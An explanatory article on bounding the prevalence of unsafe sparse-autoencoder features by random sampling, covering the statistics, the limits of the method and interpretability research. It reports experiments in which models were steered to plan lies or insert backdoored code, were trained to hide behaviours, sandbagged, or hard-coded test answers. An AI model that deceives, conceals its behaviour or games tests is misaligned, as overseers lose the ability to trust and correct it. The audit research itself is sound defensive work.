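# Random sampling of dictionary features to bound the prevalence of unsafe features

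## Sparse dictionaries and the hope of listing every feature

Random sampling of dictionary features is a way to audit a language model's internals when there is too much to inspect in full. An auditor first uses a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into a long list of components called features, sometimes millions of them. The auditor then draws some features at random, inspects each one for signs of something unsafe, such as deception or knowledge of how to build a weapon, and uses the result to put a limit on how common unsafe features are in the whole list. The statistics are the same as for a factory inspector who tests a few hundred bulbs from a shipment. Most of the difficulties arise because a list of features is a stranger object than a shipment of bulbs.

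### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises in turn. The model predicts the next token from the final list. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular for experiments, the list passed from layer to layer (the "residual stream") has 512 numbers per token.

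*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), based on work done mostly at the AI company Anthropic, observed that a single number, or neuron, in a language model seems rarely to stand for one recognisable thing. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation starts from the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, that is, as a particular mixture of the numbers. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A feature is a concept or property that the model represents. When several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

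A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data. One network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it began to store extra features with some overlap. In a larger version, with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in opposed pairs, where one direction was the exact negative of the other.

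Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so they interfere little. As an example of rare features, the paper cites those for people with only a modest public presence, including several of its own authors. Language models store information about such people, though each presumably appears far less than once in a million tokens. Giving each person a dimension would waste space.

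### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

If superposition is right, interpreting a model first requires recovering its hidden directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this by training a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the model's activations. The middle layer of this network may be wider than the activation itself, but only a few of its units should be active at a time.

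Write **x** for an activation, **f**ᵢ for the i-th direction that the autoencoder has learned, and bᵢ for a learned offset. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The encoding step computes how active each unit is:

cᵢ = ReLU(**f**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

The decoding step rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

**x̂** = c₁**f**₁ + c₂**f**₂ + … + cₙ**f**ₙ

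Training adjusts the directions and offsets to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ). The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation using few units. The constant α sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

A made-up example with two dimensions and three directions shows the arithmetic. Let **f**₁ = (1, 0), **f**₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and **f**₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), with every offset equal to −0.2, and let the activation be **x** = (−1.2, 1.6). The three dot products are −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56. After the offset and the ReLU, the three units have activities 0, 1.8 and 0. Decoding gives 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.08, 1.44), which is slightly shorter than **x**, with a squared error of 0.04. One unit out of three accounts for nearly all of the activation. To find out what that unit stands for, an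 auditor collects passages of text on which it is active and looks for what they have in common.

The full set of directions is the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. The literature often calls latents "features" too, which makes them easy to confuse with the model's own features. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished the model's unknown "network features" from the "dictionary features" that the autoencoder has learned. The aim is for every network feature to have a close match in the dictionary, but the training objective does not guarantee this. It rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents, and a latent may match a network feature well, badly or not at all.

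Even well-behaved latents can divide up text in unexpected ways. One latent in the 2023 study was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". It did not respond to every apostrophe, and other latents covered those in "we'll" and "don't". A count of latents would therefore include several for what might be a single concept. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any of them.

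### The wish for a universal quantifier

The interest in a complete list of features came from concerns about safety. Testing a model shows how it behaves only on the inputs somebody thought to try, but people worried about deception want a claim about all inputs. Elhage and colleagues suggested that an inventory of features might supply it. They wrote of having a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation, which would let researchers make claims about every feature and so rule out whole classes of mechanism, including ones no tester had imagined.

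They pointed out in a note that the simplest version of the idea, showing that the list contains no feature for deception, fails. A model that represents the world will represent the unsavoury parts of it, and a model that can summarise a spy novel needs some representation of lying. It would be more useful to show that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features through which the model computes its output. That requires both the complete list and an account of how its entries interact.

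Olah (2023) restated the ambition in *Interpretability Dreams*. He observed that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case and must also hold on unfamiliar inputs. He suggested that a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", but he called this "a vague, highly speculative idea" and said it depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

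By then the idea was becoming known as enumerative safety. Cunningham and colleagues described it as an ambitious dream of their field. The aim was to explain a model's computations using a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive. They presented their autoencoders as a step towards this, but reported that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer.

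### From reading everything to reading some of it

Those first dictionaries had only thousands of latents, so a determined team could have examined every latent in one. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues scored only 150 latents from each dictionary when they compared the interpretability of their latents with that of other methods' features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) settled the question of scale the next year in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by training three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many latents in the larger two were dead, meaning they never activated on a test sample of ten million tokens, which complicates sampling from the full list. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. The reading time assumes one minute per live latent and a 2,000-hour working year.

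| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately | Years of work for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 9 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 23 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 98 |

One minute is little time to decide what a latent represents, let alone whether it is dangerous. The 98 years would also cover only one place in the network, since all three dictionaries describe the residual stream at the model's middle layer.

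On any given token, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active in each dictionary, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Somebody who wants to know what the model computed at one word of a conversation therefore has at most a few hundred entries to examine, which is practical when investigating an incident. Examining them reveals very little about the rest of the dictionary, because 300 latents are about one in 39,000 of the live latents in the largest one.

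Templeton and colleagues found latents related to backdoors in code, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy and making biological weapons, which are the kind an auditor would look for. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Their work showed that such latents exist in the dictionary of a commercial model, but searching for striking examples cannot establish what share of the dictionary they make up.

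Another language model could do the reading in far less than 98 years. Templeton and colleagues already had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate roughly a thousand activations for each of several latents against a proposed description, and labelling millions of entries this way is no longer prohibitively expensive. But Olah had already warned that anyone who relies on AI to audit the safety of AI needs some reason to trust the auditor, and that many of the ways around this problem would probably make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other approaches to safety. He did not think the problem insurmountable. People would still have to check the machine's labels against their own judgement, and with twelve million labels they could check only a sample.

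### The ambition in 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile, some of the people who had invested most in sparse autoencoders were losing confidence in them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders on a practical task with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled activations. The task was to detect prompts in which a user intends harm, including prompts that used jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) absent from the training examples.

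The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier limited to one latent could not fit even its training examples. With about twenty latents, it fitted them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Because of these results and negative results from other groups, the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It kept them as a tool, since they had helped it spot accidental formatting differences between its datasets.

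The experiment is less direct evidence against listing every feature than it may look. Harmful intent is a category that people drew up, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the model may have no single feature for it. In that case, the autoencoder worked as intended and the probe combined many features. More generally, nobody has an independent record of a language model's "true" features to check a dictionary against, and Smith and colleagues were unsure that a canonical set exists at all. If there is none, then "every feature" has no fixed meaning, and better training will not produce a complete list.

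In a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used sparse autoencoders himself, agreed that people who saw the method as a stepping stone to enumerative safety had reason to be disappointed. He said he had never been one of them. He thought it was unclear that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be worth much more than the vague, approximate kind. If interpretability was ever going to be useful, he argued, the approximate kind should be useful already. He attributed perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the unwanted part.

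Marks's example was a classifier that relies on a person's gender when it should not. Researchers who know about the problem can find the latents that respond to gender and remove them, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting certain tokens also worked well on this task, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder ones. An audit by random sampling has to make a claim about the dictionary entries nobody looked at, which Marks's method does not. The audit is also aimed at unanticipated problems, to which Marks gave the smaller share.

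Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda in September 2025, Wiblin reported that Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had come to think the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described the team's move from complete reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. They wrote that near-complete understanding still felt "far out of reach", though they did not call the attempt useless or rule out that time and investment would change this. They regretted spending much of 2024 improving autoencoders' trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without knowing what a lower but non-zero error would mean for anyone trying to understand the model.

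Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team historically focused on fully understanding a network by decomposing it into interpretable components. Over the preceding year, the team had shifted its priorities substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehave and monitoring reasoning that they do not put into words.

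Cammarata questioned the need for dictionaries in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are legible. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports part of this. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, and a judge using written descriptions of neurons could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.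 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

If Cammarata is right, an auditor could list the model's own neurons instead of the latents in a learned dictionary, whose relation to the model's features is uncertain. The list would still be long, and a few percent of the neurons on it would still be obscure. With either list, the auditor will have the budget to inspect only a few hundred or a few thousand entries carefully. If an auditor reads a thousand latents drawn at random from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and finds nothing of concern, the question is what that result implies about the millions nobody has read.

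## What a uniform random sample bounds, and why rare features escape it

If an auditor found no concerning latents in a random sample of a thousand from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, they could bound the share of concerning latents at about 0.3%, or 36,000 of the roughly 12 million live latents. That would rule out a dictionary in which one latent in a hundred is dangerous, but not one with 30,000 dangerous latents. These bounds assume that the auditor labels every inspected latent correctly.

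### The zero-hit bound

Let p be the prevalence, the fraction of live latents that are concerning. The probability that n independent random draws include no concerning latents is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the prevalence is 1%, a sample of 1,000 will include none about four times in 100,000. If it is 0.1%, the sample will include none 37% of the time. Finding no concerning latents in such a sample is therefore very strong evidence against a prevalence of 1% but weak evidence against 0.1%.

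The zero-hit bound is the prevalence at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it, for example, when no patient in a drug trial had a bad reaction. With n = 1,000, the exact formula gives 0.299% and the shortcut gives 0.300%.

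| Latents inspected, none concerning | Upper limit on prevalence, 95% confidence | Concerning latents still possible among 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 354,000 |
| 299 | 1.00% | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 360 |

The percentage limit does not depend on the size of the dictionary. A clean sample of 1,000 latents gives a limit of 0.3% whether the dictionary has 30,000 live latents or 12 million, but 0.3% of the smaller one is only about 90 latents. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% replaces the 3 in the shortcut with 4.6, so the limit for the same sample rises only to 0.46%, or about 55,000 latents in the larger dictionary.

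### Samples with a hit, and samples without replacement

Suppose one of the thousand latents turns out to be concerning. The standard method for this case is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the largest prevalence at which a sample would contain that few hits, or fewer, at least 5% of the time. For a single hit it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no hits and the second is the probability of exactly one. With n = 1,000, the solution is about 0.47%, or 57,000 latents. Two hits would raise the limit to 0.63%, and five hits to 1.05%.

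The same reasoning in reverse gives a lower limit. If prevalence were below about 0.005%, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would contain a hit. So an auditor who finds one concerning latent in a random thousand has grounds to think the dictionary contains at least 600 of them. Each limit has a 5% chance of error, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, work out bounds of this kind for searches through large collections, such as a search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Reviewers read the documents the search returns, and the bounds concern how many relevant ones it missed. The same mathematics applies to latents. They point out that the Clopper–Pearson limit is "exact" in the sense that its confidence is never lower than stated. The confidence is often somewhat higher,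 which makes the limit conservative.

So far each draw has been independent, as if the auditor put every latent back before drawing the next. In practice nobody inspects the same latent twice. If N latents include M concerning ones, the chance that n draws without replacement miss them all is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the zero-hit case of the hypergeometric distribution. Every harmless latent that the auditor removes leaves the remainder slightly richer in concerning ones, so a clean sample is a little less likely than with replacement and the limit is a little tighter. For 1,000 draws from 12 million the improvement is one or two latents out of 36,000. The correction starts to matter when the sample is a sizeable part of the dictionary. After six million clean draws, the independent-draw formula leaves room for five concerning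 latents and the hypergeometric one for four.

### What a prior contributes

The 95% describes the sampling procedure. The dictionary is fixed, and so is its prevalence p. If p were 0.3% or higher, fewer than one random sample in twenty would contain no unsafe features. To state the probability that p is below some figure, an auditor needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the sample is drawn.

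The Beta distribution is a convenient prior because a clean sample of n latents turns a Beta(a, b) prior into a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 clean draws, it gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/1001), practically the same 0.3% as before. The posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Here it is about 0.1%, so the auditor would expect, on average, 12,000 concerning latents in the dictionary even though none appeared in the sample.

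Other priors give different limits. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, and it lowers the limit to about 0.19%, or 23,000 latents. An auditor who already expects about one concerning latent in 10,000 might use Beta(1, 9999), which lowers the limit from 36,000 latents to about 3,300. Most of that reduction comes from the prior, because this auditor's limit was already 3,600 before drawing any latents. Using this prior is equivalent to starting from a flat prior and counting 9,998 latents as clean without inspecting them.

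The dependence is worst for the claim auditors would most like to make, that the dictionary contains no concerning latents. Suppose one auditor gives this a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over all prevalences from 0 to 100%. After 1,000 clean draws, the probability of "none" rises to 99.9%. A second auditor also starts at 50%, but thinks that if there are any concerning latents, there are exactly ten. The same sample raises this auditor's probability of "none" only to 50.02%, and the second auditor's alternative is closer to what people worry about.

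### Conditions on the draw

The bound holds only if every latent in the population had the same chance of selection, or if the auditor corrects for unequal rates. The first thousand entries in a feature browser do not meet this condition, and neither do a thousand latents that happen to have tidy labels. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, illustrates how much the choice of eligible latents can matter. It sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. In an earlier comparison, the researchers had matched latents in a way that left only a high-frequency band, where almost none were clearly interpretable. Neither band would give a reliable estimate for the whole dictionary.

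The auditor also needs to define the population. If an auditor draws 1,000 entries from the full list of 33.6 million, about 65% will be dead, leaving about 350 live latents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the bound still holds when only some of the draws land in the population of interest, as long as the auditor computes it from the number that do. For 350 live latents the bound is 0.85%, well above the 0.3% for a sample of 1,000.

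The auditor must fix the sample size, or at least the stopping rule, before seeing any labels. Suppose 0.3% of latents are concerning. A single random sample of 1,000 has no concerning latents about 5% of the time, which is the error rate the auditor accepted. If the auditor instead keeps drawing new samples of 1,000 until one has no concerning latents, and reports only that one, the chance of having such a sample to report within ten attempts is about 40%. The auditor can still stop early or continue longer if the rule for doing so is set beforehand and the bound has been proved to hold under it.

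The definition of "concerning" needs the same treatment. An auditor who finds a latent for lies in spy novels, and then decides that fiction should not count, has turned a hit into a clean sample. The revised definition may be better, but the labels that prompted the revision cannot also support a bound under it, so the auditor has to draw a new sample. An auditor with several definitions can write them all down at the start and divide the permitted error among them. If a sample of 1,000 has no hits under any of ten definitions, the upper limit for each is 0.53% instead of 0.30%, and all ten limits hold simultaneously at 95% confidence.

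### The cost of excluding a rare latent

A sample of n latents, drawn without replacement from the dictionary's N = 12 million, includes any particular latent with probability n/N. To have a 95% chance of including that latent, the auditor must inspect 95% of the dictionary, or 11.4 million latents. At one minute per latent, this would take one reader 95 years of work.

If the dictionary contains m concerning latents and the auditor only needs to catch one, the task is easier. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a sufficient sample size for 95% confidence of

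n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/m))

With m = 10 this is about 26% of the dictionary, still more than three million latents.

| Concerning latents in the dictionary | Sample size for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Chance that a sample of 1,000 contains a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 million | 0.008% |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 0.08% |
| 100 | 354,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 36,000 | 8% |
| 36,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

Except in the top rows, the first two columns multiply to about 36 million, three times the size of the dictionary, so the auditor has to read ten times as much to rule out a group of latents one-tenth as large.

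A cleverer procedure might seem able to escape this, for example one that chooses each latent to inspect in the light of the labels so far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that it cannot do much better. Imagine running an audit on a dictionary with no concerning latents, where it inspects T of them and issues a pass. Now plant m concerning latents in random positions. The chance that the audit touches any of them is at most mT/N. If it touches none, it sees exactly the same labels as before and issues the same pass, this time wrongly. Let δ be the largest acceptable probability of a wrong pass, and β the largest acceptable probability of failing a dictionary that has nothing wrong with it. Then the average number of latents inspected in the clean dictionary must be at least

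(1 − β − δ) × N/m

For a single latent, with δ at 5% and β close to zero, this is again about 95% of the dictionary, so simple random sampling is close to the best possible in that case.

The proof applies to audits that must be valid no matter which latents are concerning. An auditor who reliably knew where to look could do better, but the result would then depend on that knowledge as well as on the sample. Having a language model label every latent would leave none uninspected, but the audit would again depend on whether the labels can be trusted.

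### One dangerous latent or thousands

Whether these figures make random sampling useless depends partly on how many latents a dangerous behaviour needs. If one is enough, a limit of 36,000 gives little reassurance, and there is some evidence that one can be enough. Templeton and colleagues "clamped" individual latents, holding a latent's activity at a chosen value while the model wrote. When they clamped a latent for backdoors to a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input through it. When they clamped a latent for secrecy from their smallest dictionary to five times its highest observed activity, the model planned, in its private scratchpad, to lie to the user.

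These results show that pushing the model along one direction can produce the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about normal operation, where the secrecy latent had never been observed near that strength. Templeton and colleagues made a similar point about a latent for hatred and slurs, which they clamped to twenty times its maximum. They compared such interventions to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist. In ordinary use, a behaviour may need many latents acting together.

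That possibility allows a reply to the pessimistic argument. If a behaviour is spread over many latents, a random sample has many chances to hit one of them. Dictionaries do split concepts across latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study the personas of AI assistants, assumes that one feature typically occupies two or three latents, based on earlier measurements of an average between 1.5 and 3.

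The reply is correct about the direction of the effect, but the effect is small at these sizes. With three relevant latents, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.025% chance of a hit, and with eleven, 0.09%. An even chance requires about 8,300 relevant latents. A broad behaviour such as deception could conceivably involve that many, if the count includes latents for secrecy, manipulation, other people's beliefs and so on, but nobody has published such a count. Hits of this kind would also be hard to recognise, because a latent that carries a thousandth of a dangerous behaviour may look harmless by itself. The auditor would need a definition of "concerning" wide enough to include it, and that definition would also include many harmless latents.

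In their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues described latents for backdoors, self-improving AI, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time, biological weapons and scam emails. If these seven were the only concerning latents among the 12 million, a random sample of a thousand would include at least one of them about once in 1,700 attempts. Almost every auditor who drew such a sample would find no concerning latents, and the bound of 0.3% would be correct.

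Random sampling therefore can't establish enumerative safety, which requires a claim about every feature. It is more useful for finding out whether concerning latents are common. If a training fault had left 1% of the dictionary connected to a kind of hostility that nobody had thought to test for, a random sample of a thousand latents would almost certainly contain several examples, and an auditor reading with an open mind could notice them. A clean sample makes that scenario very unlikely. It also suggests that further random reading would be a poor way to find any remaining concerning latents, since the auditor would have to inspect more than 300 latents on average to find each one.

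### Targeted search

Researchers who want to find dangerous latents generally use targeted searches rather than random sampling. If a dictionary has seven concerning latents among 12 million, a person reading in random order would read about 1.5 million, on average, before finding the first.

The simplest alternative is to give the model a prompt on the subject and see which latents become active. Templeton and colleagues mainly used this strategy. Because the most active latents often concern punctuation or particular words, the researchers also used sets of prompts, keeping only latents that were active on every relevant prompt and inactive on unrelated ones. For some topics, they had a Claude model write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

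*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applied the contrast on a larger scale, running 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, through a model with a dictionary of 12,288 latents. It kept the 75 latents whose average activity differed between the two halves by more than a set threshold. Of these, 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

A search can also start from the model's output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, describes choosing a prompt with some desired and undesired next words, then ranking latents by activity multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each latent affects the choice between those words. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the language model GPT-2, the researchers quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Holding the profanity latent at negative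 values made the model swear much less.

Templeton and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings, so once a search has found one latent of interest, its neighbours are worth checking. *SAFER* (2025) reports that latents related to safety formed clusters in dictionaries for several small models, and that safe and unsafe latents were largely separate within those clusters. This clustering helps a search considerably but makes no difference to a uniform random sample, which is drawn without regard to the latents' directions.

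In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automated auditor can use this kind of search. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent then tried to identify the behaviour by chatting with the model and using one other tool. The sparse autoencoder tool ran 50 fixed, general-purpose prompts and took the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then discarded latents it judged to be about syntax, and whole positions where the active latents had no common theme.

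In one group of models, the search clearly helped the agent identify one of the hidden behaviours, a bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder had brought up latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Some other tools worked better on this behaviour. With one that started the model's replies in many different ways, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Across all the models, the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit.

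Two of the failures show how a search can go wrong. In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped to find this behaviour. A plausible reason is that general-purpose prompts rarely include the trigger, and latents that stay inactive never enter the ranking. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The agent saw an active latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

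Reading a search's results puts no limit on how many concerning latents the search missed, however well it performs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing any dictionary with a second one that is identical on everything the search returned, but in which every other latent is concerning. The auditor sees the same labels in both cases and must draw the same conclusion. A limit that is valid for the second dictionary must allow for every latent outside the search results being concerning, so it rules nothing out for those latents in either dictionary. More labels from inside the search results do not help, and neither does any amount of unlabelled data.

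The remedy is to sample from the part of the dictionary that the search left out. Suppose a search returns 200,000 latents, and the auditor reads them all and finds 500 that are concerning. The auditor then draws 1,000 at random from the other 11.8 million and finds none. The number missed is at most 0.299% of 11.8 million, or about 35,300. The dictionary could therefore contain up to 35,800 concerning latents, so the auditor can certify only that the search caught at least 1.4% of them, though it may have caught them all. To certify that it caught at least half, the auditor would need to sample about 70,000 latents from the remainder and find none that are concerning.

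### Published audits

No published audit of a language model appears to report a bound of this kind on unsafe latents. Researchers have sampled latents at random, but to answer other questions. Templeton and colleagues compared 50 random latents with 50 random neurons by eye. They then ran an automated comparison on 100 of each, in which Claude 3 Opus explained each one and tried to predict its activity on new text. The latents were more interpretable than the neurons in both comparisons. Templeton and colleagues did not report how many of the sampled latents were concerning. If none of the 100 had been, the upper bound on prevalence would have been about 3%.

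*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* randomly sampled 25 latents to check a language model's labels against the researchers' own judgement. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models trained to underperform deliberately on tests, looked at the latents most active during evaluations. In two of the sandbagging models, these included latents for programming errors, hedging and refusal. The researchers thought an auditor might have taken them as evidence of sandbagging, though they disagreed about how useful sparse autoencoders would have been during the exercise. Because they selected latents by activity, their findings can't be used to estimate how common such latents are in the dictionary.

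*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) comes closer mathematically. It uses a held-out sample and a sparse autoencoder to calculate an upper bound, with a stated confidence, on a model's average prediction error. But it samples inputs to the model rather than latents from the dictionary, and the bound doesn't depend on how many of those latents are dangerous.

The gap is partly due to the field's habits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, calls the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent problem and notes that different methods use incompatible metrics. Time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since one person spending ten minutes on each latent could review a thousand in about a month. The auditor would also have to write down what counts as unsafe before drawing the first latent, which is a harder obstacle.

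## Deciding which features are concerning, and correcting for labelling errors

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to decide how a latent must relate to a harm to count as concerning. For example, a latent may respond to text about deception, such as a court report or a spy novel. It may represent deception, activating whenever a statement is misleading, even if no word in the passage gives that away. Or it may help the model deceive by making a false answer more likely. A single latent can have all three properties, but an auditor can't tell whether it does just by reading the passages that activate it.

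### What a latent has to do to count

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show that a latent's label, or the text that activates it, can be a poor guide to whether it is concerning. The passages that most strongly activated a latent labelled "treacherous turns" included a complaint about websites that introduce adverts once they dominate a market. A latent for influence and manipulation was active on a question about staying on a boss's radar while working from home. Another latent responded to descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence, but it contributed to a refusal when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. When the reply so far was "I", this latent had the largest estimated effect in favour of "cannot" as the next word.

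The same researchers warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, and they were cautious about activity too. When they asked the model about itself, latents for destructive AI became active, but the model may use these simply to explain that its training made it harmless. Under the circuit-based approach of Elhage and colleagues, a latent would be concerning if it took part in a named circuit, such as the one that produces the model's answer when there is a motive to lie. To apply that definition, the auditor needs an account of the circuit, which a list of activating passages does not provide.

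A label that mentions deception may be poor evidence that the feature plays a role in deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, gave 38 language models the transcript of a party game in which each model held a secret role and could win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. In published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, most features with machine-written labels such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during the lies, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. They also turned deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept lying, although the same technique stopped it from mentioning bananas. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary.

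Another experiment used prompts that invited insider trading. The latents that best separated replies where the model traded from replies where it refused had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "securities market regulation". An auditor relying on the labels would not have flagged any of them as concerning. That might have been right, since the latents may only reflect differences between the prompts.

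*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect a mismatch. It assigns each latent an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the text that activates the latent matches the words most closely associated with its direction. The output score measures how well those words match the latent's effect on what the model writes. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering the model, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the subject.

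Definitions based on text are at least easy to apply. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers collected queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and had a language model rewrite each query without the sensitive concept. For example, it changed "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces" in the description of a shooting game. A latent counted as safety-related if more than 75% of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it activated on more than 20% of the queries containing the concept. Anyone with the same queries could repeat the test, but it selects latents that respond to a subject, regardless of what the model does with them. The researchers acknowledge that their analyses are mainly correlational and that their categories leave out deceptive alignment, in which a model only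 pretends to share its developers' aims.

The choice of definition can change the prevalence by a large factor. In the following invented example, an auditor tests the same 1,000 random latents against three definitions and computes a separate 95% limit for each.

| Definition of "concerning" | Hits in 1,000 | Upper limit on prevalence | Possible among 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on text about a harm | 20 | 2.89% | 347,000 |
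| Makes harmful output more likely when turned up | 4 | 0.91% | 110,000 |
| Takes part when the model itself deceives | 0 | 0.30% | 36,000 |

All three limits could be correct for the same dictionary, so a limit means little without its definition. The narrowest definition gives the lowest limit, but it is also the hardest to test for, and finding zero such latents may only mean that the test was weak. It would take less work to read the passages that activate each sampled latent, pick out the twenty latents that meet the broad definition, and run experiments only on those. However, this would miss any latent that helps the model deceive but is active on ordinary passages about quantities and regulations.

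### How an inspection works

To inspect a latent, a person or a language model usually reads a collection of passages on which it is active and writes an explanation, often a single sentence. A second reader, who sees the explanation but not the activations, then predicts where the latent will be active in held-out text. The explanation's score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activations.

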